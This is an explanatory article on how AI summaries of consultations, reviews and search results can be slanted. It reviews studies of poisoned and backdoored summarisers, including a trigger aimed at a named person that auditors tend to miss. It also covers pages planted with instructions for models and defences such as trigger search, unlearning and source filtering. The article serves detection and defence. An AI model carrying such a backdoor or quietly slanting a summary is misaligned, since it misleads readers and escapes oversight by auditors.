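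The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which predicts how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with those of real people, which is only moderate but much higher than the general-purpose LLMs they tried as judges achieved.

To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. All the summarisers represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question on whether tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and about 0.02 for an open question on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers think the gap was larger for tariffs because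 fewer respondents to that question held minority views.

The researchers then extended the test to all ten questions, using software to identify unusual opinions. The average gap was 0.036, about 34 times the gap between randomly chosen groups, and it was similar for every model (0.031 to 0.040). The pattern is consistent but not large. Given how they converted the ratings, a gap of 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 points on the original five-point scale, and 0.08 to about 0.6.

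This kind of gap isn't necessarily unfair. A summary that gives each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it will give a rare view less space. An unusual comment may also be harder to condense, whichever side it takes. But consultations are often held to find problems that most people haven't noticed, and one respondent may be the only person who knows that ambulances use the street.

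The order of the comments mattered less than the position bias in summaries of parliamentary debates would suggest. Zhu and colleagues mention sensitivity to input order as a risk, but when they tested GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, neither model consistently favoured any part of the list. With these two models, a respondent would probably have gained nothing by commenting first.

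### How someone could use the weakness

Zhu and colleagues did not study manipulation, but people can exploit a predictable weakness if they know about it. In the consultation on the car-free street, 25 of the 40 opponents were traders worried about deliveries. Suppose the other 15 each had a different reason, such as access for wheelchair users or noise in the next street. The traders would form a recognisable group, while the other 15 would look like outliers.

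If supporters of the plan then added 100 AI-written comments in favour, the opponents' share would fall from 40% to 20%, and each of the 15 separate objections would go from appearing in one comment in 100 to one in 200. The summariser might drop these objections even if the supporters never attacked or mentioned them, and its summary could still be accurate about the comments it received.

Opponents could respond by agreeing to raise the same objection, so that it no longer looks unusual. This is ordinary campaigning, but it rewards groups with someone to coordinate them, and the council learns less about the variety of problems.

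The organiser could exploit the same weakness without altering the comments or searching for a prompt. A council that is happy with the majority view needs only to use an AI summary and leave its usual bias towards that view uncorrected. It might also ask a yes-or-no question instead of an open one, since the gap was larger for the yes-or-no question about tariffs than for the open question about AI. But the comparison included only one question of each type, so it is weak evidence that the wording caused the difference.

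### Are human summarisers any better?

Gudiño and colleagues report that participants in the UK experiment that supplied the opinions for the injection tests preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Participants also rated the AI's statements as less polarising and better at reflecting minority views. The preference is modest, since 50% would be a tie, but it shows that an AI summary can at least match the work of a person trying to be fair.

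This is compatible with the results from DeliberationBank. Zhu and colleagues compared how well AI summaries covered minority opinions with how well they covered other opinions. They didn't compare AI summaries with human ones, which might leave a larger gap. The tasks also differed greatly in size. A mediator can consider each of five opinions, but nobody can give the same attention to each of 1,000.

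Human officials are also biased. According to the Brennan Center, US regulators have a well-documented tendency to discount comments about values and preferences in favour of a few detailed technical ones, which often come from industry or other established groups. When tens or hundreds of thousands of comments arrive, officials give most of them only cursory attention. An AI summary could help by pointing out concerns that officials would otherwise skip.

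Organisations also slant their own summaries on purpose. In another part of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero built AI agents from the records of Swiss members of parliament, had each party's agents deliberate, and compared the resulting statements with the parties' press releases. The AI statements covered a wider range of views within the party, mainly for left and centre parties. But press releases are a weak standard for comparison, because parties write them partly to look united. Gudiño-Rosero also notes that a statement can include everyone's concerns and still hide their disagreement.

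Human summarisers do have some advantages against manipulation. An official will not follow an instruction in a comment to ignore all the others. A respondent can test 20 drafts on a public model before submitting one, but can't do that with an official. If many councils use the same model, a comment that steers the summary of one consultation may also work in others.

The UK experiment also had a safeguard that the injection tests lacked. Participants saw the AI's statements, criticised them and chose the final version, so a group of five could have rejected a statement the AI had written on one member's instructions. In a consultation with thousands of respondents, most never see the summary before the decision unless the organiser publishes a draft and asks whether it represents what they wrote.

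## Why is a slanted summary harder to notice than disinformation?

Respondents who see a draft summary of a consultation can check whether it reflects what they wrote. Most people who read AI summaries wrote none of the source material, so they have nothing to compare the summary with. Disinformation is easier to expose, at least in theory, because it contains a false claim that a critic can disprove. The argument that slanted summaries are harder to notice has five premises:

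- No sentence in the summary has to be false, so fact-checkers find nothing wrong.
- Readers don't have the sources, or don't open them.
- Different users get different answers, so critics have no single text to expose.
- The summary seems neutral.
- Summarisers make so many innocent mistakes that a deliberate slant looks like one more.

The claim that slanted summaries are hard to notice is separate from the claim that they change opinions, though people often combine the two. A newspaper can influence readers who know its politics well, and a slant that nobody notices may have no effect. Researchers have tested influence much more than they have tested whether people notice a slant.

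### Do slanted summaries change opinions?

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, after being instructed to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary.

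Participants then used six-point scales to rate their attitude to the topic, their intentions (such as how likely they were to drink raw milk) and their support for a related policy. The table shows how far the summaries moved average ratings in the direction of their slant, compared with the control group.

| Measure | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
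| Intentions | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Policy support | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

The summaries added no information to the page, so selecting and repeating one side's points was enough to shift opinions. Summaries at the top changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but position made no significant difference to intentions or policy support. The shifts in attitude were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the material was also factually wrong, as the researchers told participants afterwards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of summaries that are true but slanted.

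A much smaller study found a larger effect on shopping decisions. It appears in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), a later version of their paper on how summaries change the tone of their sources. They picked neutral or negative product reviews that an LLM had summarised as positive, and had people read either the original reviews or the summaries. Participants chose the product about 84% of the time after reading the summary, compared with 52% after reading the original. The summaries also made them willing to pay 4.5% more.

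UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that the study had only 70 participants and that the team deliberately chose extreme changes of tone. Such changes rarely happen by accident. In the tests that Alessa and colleagues reported earlier, each of four models turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary only about 4% of the time. That low rate is less reassuring when someone is manipulating the summary, because a seller would aim for exactly that change.

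The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the slant, because a summary differs from a review in length and style as well as tone. A fairer control group would have read accurate summaries. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes the task as a choice between two manufacturers. If so, 52% is close to the 50% expected from people with no preference.

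In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording more tightly. They took Amazon's AI summaries of reviews for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, and reversed the judgements by hand to create a positive and a negative version of each. For example, they changed "easy to set up" to "hard to set up" and kept the rest of the sentence the same. The 278 participants first read the seller's description, then either the summary or four customer reviews, then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

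On average, the summary moved attitudes 0.64 points towards its own tone. The researchers' coefficients imply a shift of about 0.9 points when the summary came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after them. Negative summaries had far more effect than positive ones. When shown first, negative summaries lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while positive ones raised them by only 0.3, perhaps because the seller's description had already made a good impression. A manipulator might therefore gain more by slanting the summary of a competitor's product than the summary of their own. But the summaries in the study praised or criticised almost every feature, and Wang and colleagues note that real ones tend to be more measured.

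### What fact-checkers can miss

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did something close to a large-scale fact-check in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They used an LLM to split the overviews into separate claims and compare 98,020 of these with the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, at least in general terms. Of the rest, 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% contradicted one, and 1.4% were claims on which the cited pages disagreed with each other.

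This kind of check only tests the claims an overview includes, so it can't find what the overview leaves out. The second summary of the car-free street would score 100% because the comments support every sentence, even though it never mentions that 55 people were in favour. Similarly, the cited pages supported 93.7% of claims in overviews about politics, one of the highest rates for any topic, but this figure doesn't show whether the overviews treated each side fairly.

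A careful manipulator can therefore pass a fact-check. Many manipulators are less careful, or need a falsehood to get what they want, such as a company that wants credit for winning a contest that never took place. False statements also carry a legal risk that a selective summary may avoid. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) reports that a Munich court issued a preliminary ruling in June 2026 that Google was liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. A business harmed by a true but one-sided overview would probably have a weaker case.

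### Who opens the sources?

In 27 markets, 4% of people say they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Both percentages include people who don't use these services for news. Only 9% use chatbots for news, so somewhat under half of those users say they always or often click through, although people may overstate how often they check.

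A field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users any more satisfied. Convenience seems to matter more to users than confidence in the answers. Nick Hagar, a researcher at Northwestern University, told a panel that people who get news from AI "know the answers they are getting are not perfect" (Columbia Journalism Review [CJR], 2026).

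Links can even discourage checking. For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology and Innovation interviewed people in the US and India who use chatbots at least once a week. Most took links as a sign that the answer was accurate. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". Interviewees checked mainly when the stakes were high or an answer contradicted what they already believed. Readers are therefore least likely to check a summary whose slant matches their expectations.

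A reader can often disprove a false claim with a single reliable page, but to find an omission in a typical AI Overview, they might have to read all eight pages it cites. Even that wouldn't reveal the omission if the summariser ignored a whole class of sources.

Reading the sources can make a considerable difference. In the Amazon experiment, customer reviews influenced participants about as much after the summary as before it. If the reviews contradicted the summary, the odds that participants changed their rating after reading the reviews were about 2.6 times as high as when the two agreed. However, each participant saw only four reviews of a product, all with the same tone, so any contradiction was obvious. Real shoppers face hundreds of mixed reviews, which makes an unfair summary much harder to recognise.

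### Is there a shared text to expose?

Journalists can quote a false news story and publish a correction, but a chatbot's answer may exist only in one person's conversation. Answers to the same question can also differ, as Mistral's did about the village of Volnoye, and some differences depend on who is asking. Voitl and Roth cite an MIT study in which chatbots gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English, less formal education or origins outside the US. If someone complains about a slanted answer, nobody else may be able to reproduce it.

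This premise is much weaker for summaries that an organisation publishes. A council's consultation report is a single document, and a shop can show the same review summary to every customer. Anyone can save a copy and compare it with the comments or reviews, if those are public too.

Search summaries fall somewhere in between. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found an AI Overview for 64.7% of trending searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others, so two people interested in the same topic may not both see one. They still collected thousands of overviews without Google's help. If a company showed slanted summaries to millions of people, outsiders could collect a sample and examine it.

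A sample can reveal a slant only if it includes the searches where the slant appears. Only 162 of the overviews collected were about politics and 74 about health, so a slant that affected one candidate or one drug could easily have escaped notice. The researchers also ran every search from one part of the US in a browser with no history, so their method can't show whether Google gives different answers to people in other places or with different search histories.

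### Why a summary can seem neutral

The evidence that people regard chatbots as neutral is thinner than some accounts suggest. Voitl and Roth write that many respondents in CNTI's study saw chatbots this way. But CNTI conducted interviews rather than a representative survey, and it avoided giving percentages because its method couldn't show how common any view was. Many of the Indian interviewees described chatbots as neutral aggregators, and one called them "nothing but a library". Overall, though, CNTI describes its interviewees as divided between those who worried about bias in chatbots and those who thought chatbots less biased than other sources.

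The Reuters Institute found that only 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust chatbot news, compared with 17% of those who don't use them. So the people most exposed to a slanted answer are also more likely to trust it, though fewer than half say they trust chatbot news.

An answer that links to many sources may seem balanced, but the links don't show how much each source contributed. Some of CNTI's interviewees assumed that an answer citing different viewpoints must be neutral. Only one asked about the sources' relative weight, giving the example of an answer based 70% on Fox News rather than CNN.

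A balanced tone can also mislead. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of polarised social media threads led users to see the discussions as balanced. The third summary of the car-free street could have a similar effect because it uses "many" for both supporters and opponents, and readers who watch for loaded language would find none.

### How innocent mistakes provide cover

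In Google's AI Overviews, 11.0% of claims lacked clear support in the cited pages. The true error rate is probably lower. The researchers didn't collect the text of social media posts and videos, and if these supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers saved the page. Still, by the 11.0% count, 58% of the overviews contained at least one claim without clear support.

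Accidental changes of tone are common too. In the final version of their paper, Alessa and colleagues found them in 26% of summaries, so it is hard to accuse anyone on the basis of one suspicious summary. Suppose that 4% of honest review summaries come out too positive, as in their earlier tests, and that sellers have successfully manipulated 1 summary in 100. Out of 10,000 summaries, 100 would be too positive because of manipulation and 396 by accident. Someone who blamed manipulation for every overly positive summary would be wrong in about four cases out of five.

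A large sample may also fail to show whether a slant is deliberate. Unintentional errors can favor one side too, as they did in the browser audit, so a manipulator whose summaries are found to be consistently slanted can still blame the model.

### Do readers notice?

None of the three experiments on opinions and purchases reports how often participants noticed the slant. In the search experiment, Xu and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen an AI summary and how much they trusted it, but not whether it was one-sided. Participants trusted summaries of benefits and summaries of harms about equally. Every summary was one-sided, so this result doesn't show whether they would have trusted a balanced one more. Alessa and colleagues report choices and prices, but not whether anyone noticed the change of tone.

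Wang and colleagues came closest by asking participants to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had changed their rating more. The opposite mistake occurred in about 5% of cases. The researchers conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries.

Another possible explanation is that a positive summary raises someone's rating and positive reviews then confirm it. The reviews may not change the rating, but the person can reasonably find them more helpful. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and failing to recognise a summary's influence is different from failing to notice its slant.

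Participants reacted only weakly to open contradictions. The share of responses indicating that participants had enough information to decide fell from 89.3% when the summary and the reviews agreed to 80.6% when they conflicted. Many participants may have noticed the conflict and believed the reviews; one wrote, "I listen to people over AI."

A pilot for the same study suggests that people can notice a crude pattern. Testers who saw a fixed combination of positive and negative material found the bias obvious and confusing, so the main experiment varied the combinations. Outside a laboratory, few readers see several summaries next to their sources in quick succession.

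Warnings may not help much, judging by an experiment on writing assistance. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a warning that AI might distort their text, both before editing an AI-written paragraph and before choosing the version they preferred. They still endorsed the AI's text as reflecting their views, even though some of the distortions were the kind writers tend to object to, such as making their political opinions seem more extreme.

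These writers knew their own opinions, so they should have been better able to spot a distortion than someone reading a summary of unfamiliar sources. But they may have accepted distortions in return for clearer prose, whereas a reader gains nothing from a slant. The warning also didn't point to any particular sentence. A warning that a summary omits the majority's view might work better than a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

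These experiments also didn't test whether the same readers would have noticed an outright falsehood more easily. The claim that a slant is harder to notice than disinformation therefore rests only on the reasoning behind the five premises.

### Small effects and missed falsehoods

Sceptics can point out that mass persuasion is difficult, because people already have opinions and hear from friends, newspapers and opponents as well as from AI. Only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey called AI their main source of news. In the search experiment, summaries of benefits had less effect on the attitudes of people who knew the topic well, so a slant on a familiar political issue might have little effect.

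The effects may also fade. Participants in the search experiment answered immediately after seeing the page, most finished the whole study in about five minutes, and nobody asked them again a week later. Repeated exposure might renew the effect or give people more chances to notice the slant.

These objections matter most for attempts to change public opinion, and less when a summary has to influence only one decision. A shopper buys the product within minutes, before the effect fades, and a consultation summary may need to persuade only a few officials. In Southern California, one changed vote would have left the air quality board tied.

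Disinformation can also go unnoticed, as when millions of fake comments entered the net neutrality consultation. A false claim in a data void may survive for a long time because nobody has refuted it. The difference between disinformation and a slanted summary is greater once someone investigates. Evidence that a witness doesn't exist can settle the matter, but a critic who finds that a summary gave the traders too much space still has to persuade others how much space they deserved.

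## How can manipulation be detected or prevented?

A critic needs more than one odd summary to prove a slant, while the organisation running the summariser would rather stop the manipulation before anyone reads the result. What each can do depends on their access. A developer can examine the training data and the model, and a search company can filter the pages its model reads, but outsiders often have only the summaries.

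### Testing a model for a hidden slant

Hughes and colleagues built the backdoored models in ToxScreen to test whether an auditor could find a backdoor with limited information. The auditor can inspect the model's parameters and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data, no unpoisoned copy of the model and no information about the trigger. A company that downloads an open model to use as a summariser is in much the same position.

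The most successful method was trial and error. It added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary to about 150 test requests, then ranked the tokens by how often the misbehaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. More elaborate methods, which use the model's gradients to search for text that sets off the behaviour, never found the trigger.

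Trial and error takes a lot of computation, because testing 24,000 tokens with 150 requests each requires 3.6 million responses. A real audit would also be harder than this test, because the researchers had added the true trigger to the list. If the trigger could be any two tokens from the list, an auditor would have 576 million pairs to try. The test can also raise false alarms. One model misbehaved after 97% of the random tokens, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative.

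The method doesn't work at all for steering against a named person, the ToxScreen attack that most resembles synthesis manipulation, because the trigger is the person and not a particular token. The target was Elon Musk, and the most effective backdoor in each of six models made 55% to 100% of answers about him negative. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in the collection because auditors will miss it unless they already suspect who the target is.

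An auditor who suspected a slant against a particular subject could test for it with few prompts. The researchers used only 60 that named Musk. Before an election, an auditor could run a similar test for every candidate, but nobody is likely to check for a slant against a small company or a local campaigner. The auditor would also need to know how an unpoisoned model answers the same questions. Musk gets plenty of genuine criticism, and the researchers' comparison rates of 0% to 3% don't account for it because they come from prompts about other subjects.

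Ordinary ability tests gave one possible warning sign of poisoning. Most scores barely changed, but models with a negative slant shifted by up to 10% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Hughes and colleagues measured this shift by comparison with a matching unpoisoned model, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have. The slanted models also tended to score higher, so a developer could mistake the change for an improvement.

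### Repairing a poisoned summariser

Developers can try to remove poisoned examples before training, but a 2026 study found that a slant could survive such filtering. Once a model has learned a slant, deleting parts of the network doesn't reliably remove it. Hughes and colleagues tried this on models whose output turned negative after a trigger. Deleting half of certain components cut the attack's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but scores on a general knowledge test also fell, from 58% to about 44%. Deleting 90% reduced the test scores to chance and made the negativity more common than before.

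In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh describe a more precise repair for summarisers. It requires access to the model's parameters and fine-tuning data. They estimate the influence of each training example and shortlist the top 20%, reasoning that poison must be influential to work. Software then checks the shortlist for suspicious pairs of documents and summaries. To detect inverted sentiment, a classifier labels the document and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and flags the pair if one is positive and the other negative.

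The last step reverses the training on the flagged examples:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \sum_{e \in B_t} \nabla_\theta L(e,\theta_t)$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L(e,\theta)$ for its loss on example $e$. $B_t$ is a small batch of flagged examples, and $\eta$ is the step size. The plus sign, where ordinary training has a minus, makes the model worse at reproducing the poisoned examples instead of better. The steps are small, and the program stops if the quality of normal summaries falls too far.

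Thota and Nilizadeh tested the repair method on nine models and six collections of texts. When 10% of the training summaries had inverted sentiment, the method removed the unwanted behaviour in 82.9% of cases and lowered ROUGE-1 by only about 0.4 points. Across four kinds of poisoning, the average removal rate was 85.3%.

In the sentiment tests, the method's reported recall, the share of poisoned examples it found, was 88% to 93%, but the true share may be lower. The method shortlisted only 80% to 86% of the poisoned examples and can't flag an example that it didn't shortlist, so the reported recall presumably covers only the shortlist. If so, the method found about 70% to 80% of all the poisoned examples. When an attacker mixed influential poison with less influential poison, reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, although the repair still worked almost as well.

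For small models, the reversal took 14 minutes and only partly removed the unwanted behaviour, while retraining without the flagged examples took 18 minutes and removed it completely. Retraining is therefore the better choice for these models. The reversal makes more sense for LLMs, where retraining takes several hours. Estimating influence takes about three hours but is done only once, and each repair then takes about eight minutes.

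The sentiment check flags only complete reversals, so a subtle slant could get through. For example, a mildly flattering summary of a neutral article would pass, and that is closer to what a competent manipulator would plant.

Thota and Nilizadeh also propose a test for people who have only the finished model. It makes small changes to a document's opening sentences, as in their experiment on position bias, and measures how much more often the summary then omits those sentences. Clean models averaged a score of 3.0, while models with 10% poisoned data averaged 8.2 or more. A threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups perfectly.

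The threshold needs testing on new models, since the paper's rule for setting it, two standard deviations above the clean average, would put it at 6.0. The test is meant for poisoning that affects every summary, so a model biased against one company might summarize all the test articles normally and pass.

### Keeping planted pages away from the model

Even a model with no manipulated training data or bias can repeat misleading content from the web. To reduce this risk, a search company can exclude all sites with user-written content, rely on a spam policy like Google's, or assess each page individually before passing it to the model.

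Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, tested a filter on pages with planted instructions. For each query, a search engine ranks 100 pages, and the filter gives each one a risk score. The score combines the page's relevance to the query, signs of search manipulation such as repeated keywords or copied passages, and wording that resembles an instruction to a model. The filter skips any page above a threshold and moves down the ranking until it has ten pages for the model. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would exclude at most 0.5% of harmless results in a trial set.

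They then tried 300 new queries about scientific claims with four types of planted page: pages with keyword-stuffed titles, "doorway" pages that open with a summary tailored to the query, near-copies of genuine articles, and pages with keywords in hidden fields. The table shows how often the planted page was among the ten pages that reached the model. It also shows ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant pages are near the top.

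| Search method | Planted page reached the model, no filter | With filter | Change in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 94.1% | 15.8% | −0.0018 |
| Matching by related words | 84.5% | 13.8% | −0.0013 |
| Both combined | 91.6% | 15.1% | −0.0013 |

The filter cut exposure by about 83% with almost no loss in ranking quality. It wrongly excluded 0.59% to 0.65% of harmless results, slightly more than intended.

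The filter was developed using all four types of page, and no attacker tried to get around it, yet planted doorway pages still got through more than 20% of the time. The experiment also doesn't show that the filter prevents successful attacks. In a follow-up with 104 planted pages and two small models, the researchers could not confirm that either model had obeyed a planted instruction even without the filter, so they had no confirmed successes to compare against.

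The filter would probably be less useful against planted content that contains no instructions, such as the invented hot dog ranking, because it would have to rely on signs of search manipulation alone. When Zhou and colleagues used only those signs, exposure fell about as much as with the full filter, but ranking quality dropped by 0.11, roughly 80 times as much, evidently because many harmless pages show the same signs.

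In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) developed GEO Defender, a defence for pages that contain no instructions. They rewrote web pages with seven GEO methods. The rewritten pages keep the original facts and read well, so fact-checkers and filters for unnatural text have little to detect.

The defence has two parts. The first is a small model that reorders the search results before the LLM reads them. Li and colleagues trained it to rank both the original page and another relevant page above the original's rewritten version. A further training term discourages it from reordering the ordinary pages. The second is a set of guidelines on how the LLM should use its sources. Another LLM writes them by comparing answers that relied on a rewritten page with answers that didn't, and revises them over several rounds.

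Each test question came with one rewritten page among nine ordinary ones. An attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. On average across five LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the defence reduced the success rate from 50.3% to 6.2%. A filter for unnatural text left it at 50.0%, and a fixed warning in the prompt lowered it only to 47.0%.

A defence could lower the attack success rate simply by making the LLM use fewer sources, so Li and colleagues also measured how much the answers used the ordinary pages. With the defence, answers used these pages 94.1% as much as they did without an attack, compared with 87.8% under attack with no defence. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, rated answer quality almost the same. The defence also worked against four GEO methods that were not in its training data, although their developers had designed them to do well in search systems,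 not to evade this defence.

The 6.2% figure is hard to interpret because each rewritten page started as an ordinary search result, and some answers would presumably have used it anyway. If the original page had appeared in 30% of answers, an ideal defence would bring the rewritten version back to 30%. Reducing it to 6% would punish the publisher for the rewriting. That may be a good deterrent, but it would also affect a charity that hired a consultant to make its advice easier to find. Li and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than in method, and a program can't detect intent from the page alone.

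The test also included only one rewritten page per question. A network like the one that promoted the bicycle brand could place several pages in the same set of results, which might leave the defence with few ordinary pages to favour.

### Tracing contributions into the summary

Links to source comments can help readers check a summary. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) presents VoicesView, a tool for exploring public comments in which every claim in a summary links to a comment that supports it. This makes invented claims easier to catch, but the links don't show readers which objections the summariser left out.

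Participatory provenance works in the opposite direction, starting with each contribution and measuring how well the summary covers it. Mahajan (2026) introduced the method in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*. In outline, software converts each comment and each summary sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A comment has good coverage if the summary contains something close to it. In the car-free street consultation, a comment about wheelchair access would get a low score if no sentence in the summary mentioned access, even if every sentence was true.

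Mahajan applied the method to two topics in Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy. According to the first version of the paper, from April 2026, both official summaries covered the comments 8% to 9% less well than a baseline of randomly chosen participants, and effectively excluded 15% to 17% of respondents.

The revised version has a different main result. According to its abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, the official summaries had better average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The two results don't directly contradict each other because their baselines differ, but a council accused of doing worse than chance could reasonably ask which random baseline the auditor used.

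In both versions, low coverage was concentrated among critical comments. In the revised version, this was especially true of comments about educational technology and comments that expressed distrust of technology and its oversight. Mahajan also built summaries of the same length as the official ones from sentences in the comments. These covered other comments better than the official summaries did, including the comments with the worst coverage, so a lack of space doesn't fully explain the gaps.

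The method needs access to all the comments, and it measures coverage, not fairness. Embeddings can also place opposite opinions on the same subject close together, so a summary that says traders welcome the new delivery arrangements might seem to cover complaints from traders who hate them. A person still has to read a sample of the matches. Low coverage also doesn't show whether someone caused it on purpose.

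### Running the summariser again

Auditors who can use the summariser themselves can change one thing at a time and see whether the summary changes.

| What the auditor changes | What a difference may reveal | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the documents | An advantage for material in a particular position | A slant that is the same in every order |
| The names of the parties | Favour or hostility towards a name | A slant towards an argument or topic |
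| The model | Poisoning or a bias specific to one model | Biases that models share, and planted text that all of them read |

Swapping names is the most direct test for a slant like those in model spinning and ToxScreen. An auditor could exchange the two candidates in 50 news articles and check whether the summaries make the same act sound worse when one of them commits it. The swap must cover descriptions as well as names. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues also defined their target by phrases such as "the Tesla CEO", so a program that replaced only "Musk" could leave the trigger in place. The swapped articles must also be plausible, because if a swap makes a senator the head of a car company, the model may react to the absurdity instead of the name.

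Comparing models is easier because the auditor doesn't have to change the documents. If four models mention an objection and the fifth never does, the fifth is worth examining more closely. Agreement is less informative because many models share biases, such as exaggerating scientific findings or preferring AI-written text.

All of these comparisons require repeated runs. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit and summarises what its users have written. They asked it 10,000 questions, three times each. The answers varied between runs, mainly because the system retrieved different discussions. An auditor who asked each question only once before and once after swapping a name could mistake this variation for a slant. Where possible, the auditor should save the retrieved pages and run every version of the test on the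 same set.

The audit also found consistent biases that arose without deliberate manipulation. Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, and it was more likely to use formal, directive language than personal experience. This makes manipulation harder to recognise, because an auditor has to know a system's usual biases before calling a particular answer suspicious. To measure these biases, Goyal and colleagues collected 14.68 million comments from the discussions the system had retrieved.

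### An audit of the car-free street

Suppose a council publishes a ten-point summary of the 100 comments on the car-free street, and at most one point comes from the opponents, who wrote 40 of the comments. A critic might ask how often a fair summariser would produce such a summary by chance. If each point came from a randomly chosen comment, independently of the others, each would have a 40% chance of opposing the plan. With $X$ as the number of opposing points:

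$$P(X \leq 1) = 0.6^{10} + 10 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^{9} \approx 0.006 + 0.040 = 0.046$$

The first term is the chance of no opposing points, and the second is the chance of exactly one. Their total, about 4.6%, is just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so the critic might be tempted to call the summary biased.

But a sensible summariser combines comments that make the same argument instead of choosing points this way, so 25 traders worried about deliveries would normally produce one point. If the other opponents each had a different reason and the supporters shared nine popular ones, a fair summary might well have nine points in favour and one against. If the opponents had eight popular reasons, a single opposing point would be far more suspicious than the 4.6% suggests. The points also affect one another, because a summariser that has already mentioned deliveries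 is less likely to mention them again.

Even if the calculation were realistic, about one honest summary in 22 would fail the test by including no more than one opposing point. If 20 councils with the same division of opinion each published an honest summary, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would fail, but only about a 0.2% chance that five or more would. Repeated failures across many consultations are therefore much stronger evidence of manipulation than a single failure.

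Generating 20 summaries of the same consultation shows whether the published one was a fluke, but it is less useful for detecting a consistent bias. If the summariser always combines the traders' comments into one point, all 20 summaries will do so.

The auditor could make a fairer comparison by rewriting the comments so that the two sides change places. Now 55 people oppose the plan and 40 support it, including 25 traders who think it would make deliveries easier. The smaller side keeps the same number of people and the same variety of arguments. Suppose this side averages 1.5 points when it opposes the plan and 2.5 when it supports it. The size of the group can't explain the difference, so the summariser seems to be biased towards the plan.

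In the random-draw calculation, the number of opposing points has a standard deviation of about 1.5, so an auditor would need about 38 summaries of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% level. Detecting a half-point difference would take about 150 of each. Real summaries of the same comments may vary less, which would reduce the number needed, but a claim about the summariser in general would require testing it on several topics.

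The mirror test requires access to the council's model and prompt, and the comments must be rewritten without making either side more persuasive. Someone also has to decide which points count as opposing, ideally without knowing which version of the comments a summary came from. The auditor should choose the measure beforehand, as researchers do when they preregister their analyses.

### What the law covers

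Someone who proves that a summary is slanted may still have no legal remedy. The Munich case against Google, which the press reported in June 2026, shows how much depends on whether the summary is false. Two related publishing companies objected to AI Overviews that appeared in searches for their online shop's name plus the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overviews confirmed the suspicion and linked the shop to other companies' alleged subscription traps. One cited source, a law firm's warning about those companies, didn't mention the publishers.

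On 28 May, the Munich regional court (LG München I (2026)) issued a preliminary injunction against most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the AI Overviews as Google's own statements because Google's system had evaluated the search results, organised them in its own way and added claims that none of the linked pages made. The court also saw a gap in legal protection if Google were not responsible, because victims of a machine-invented claim would have nobody to sue, as PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains.

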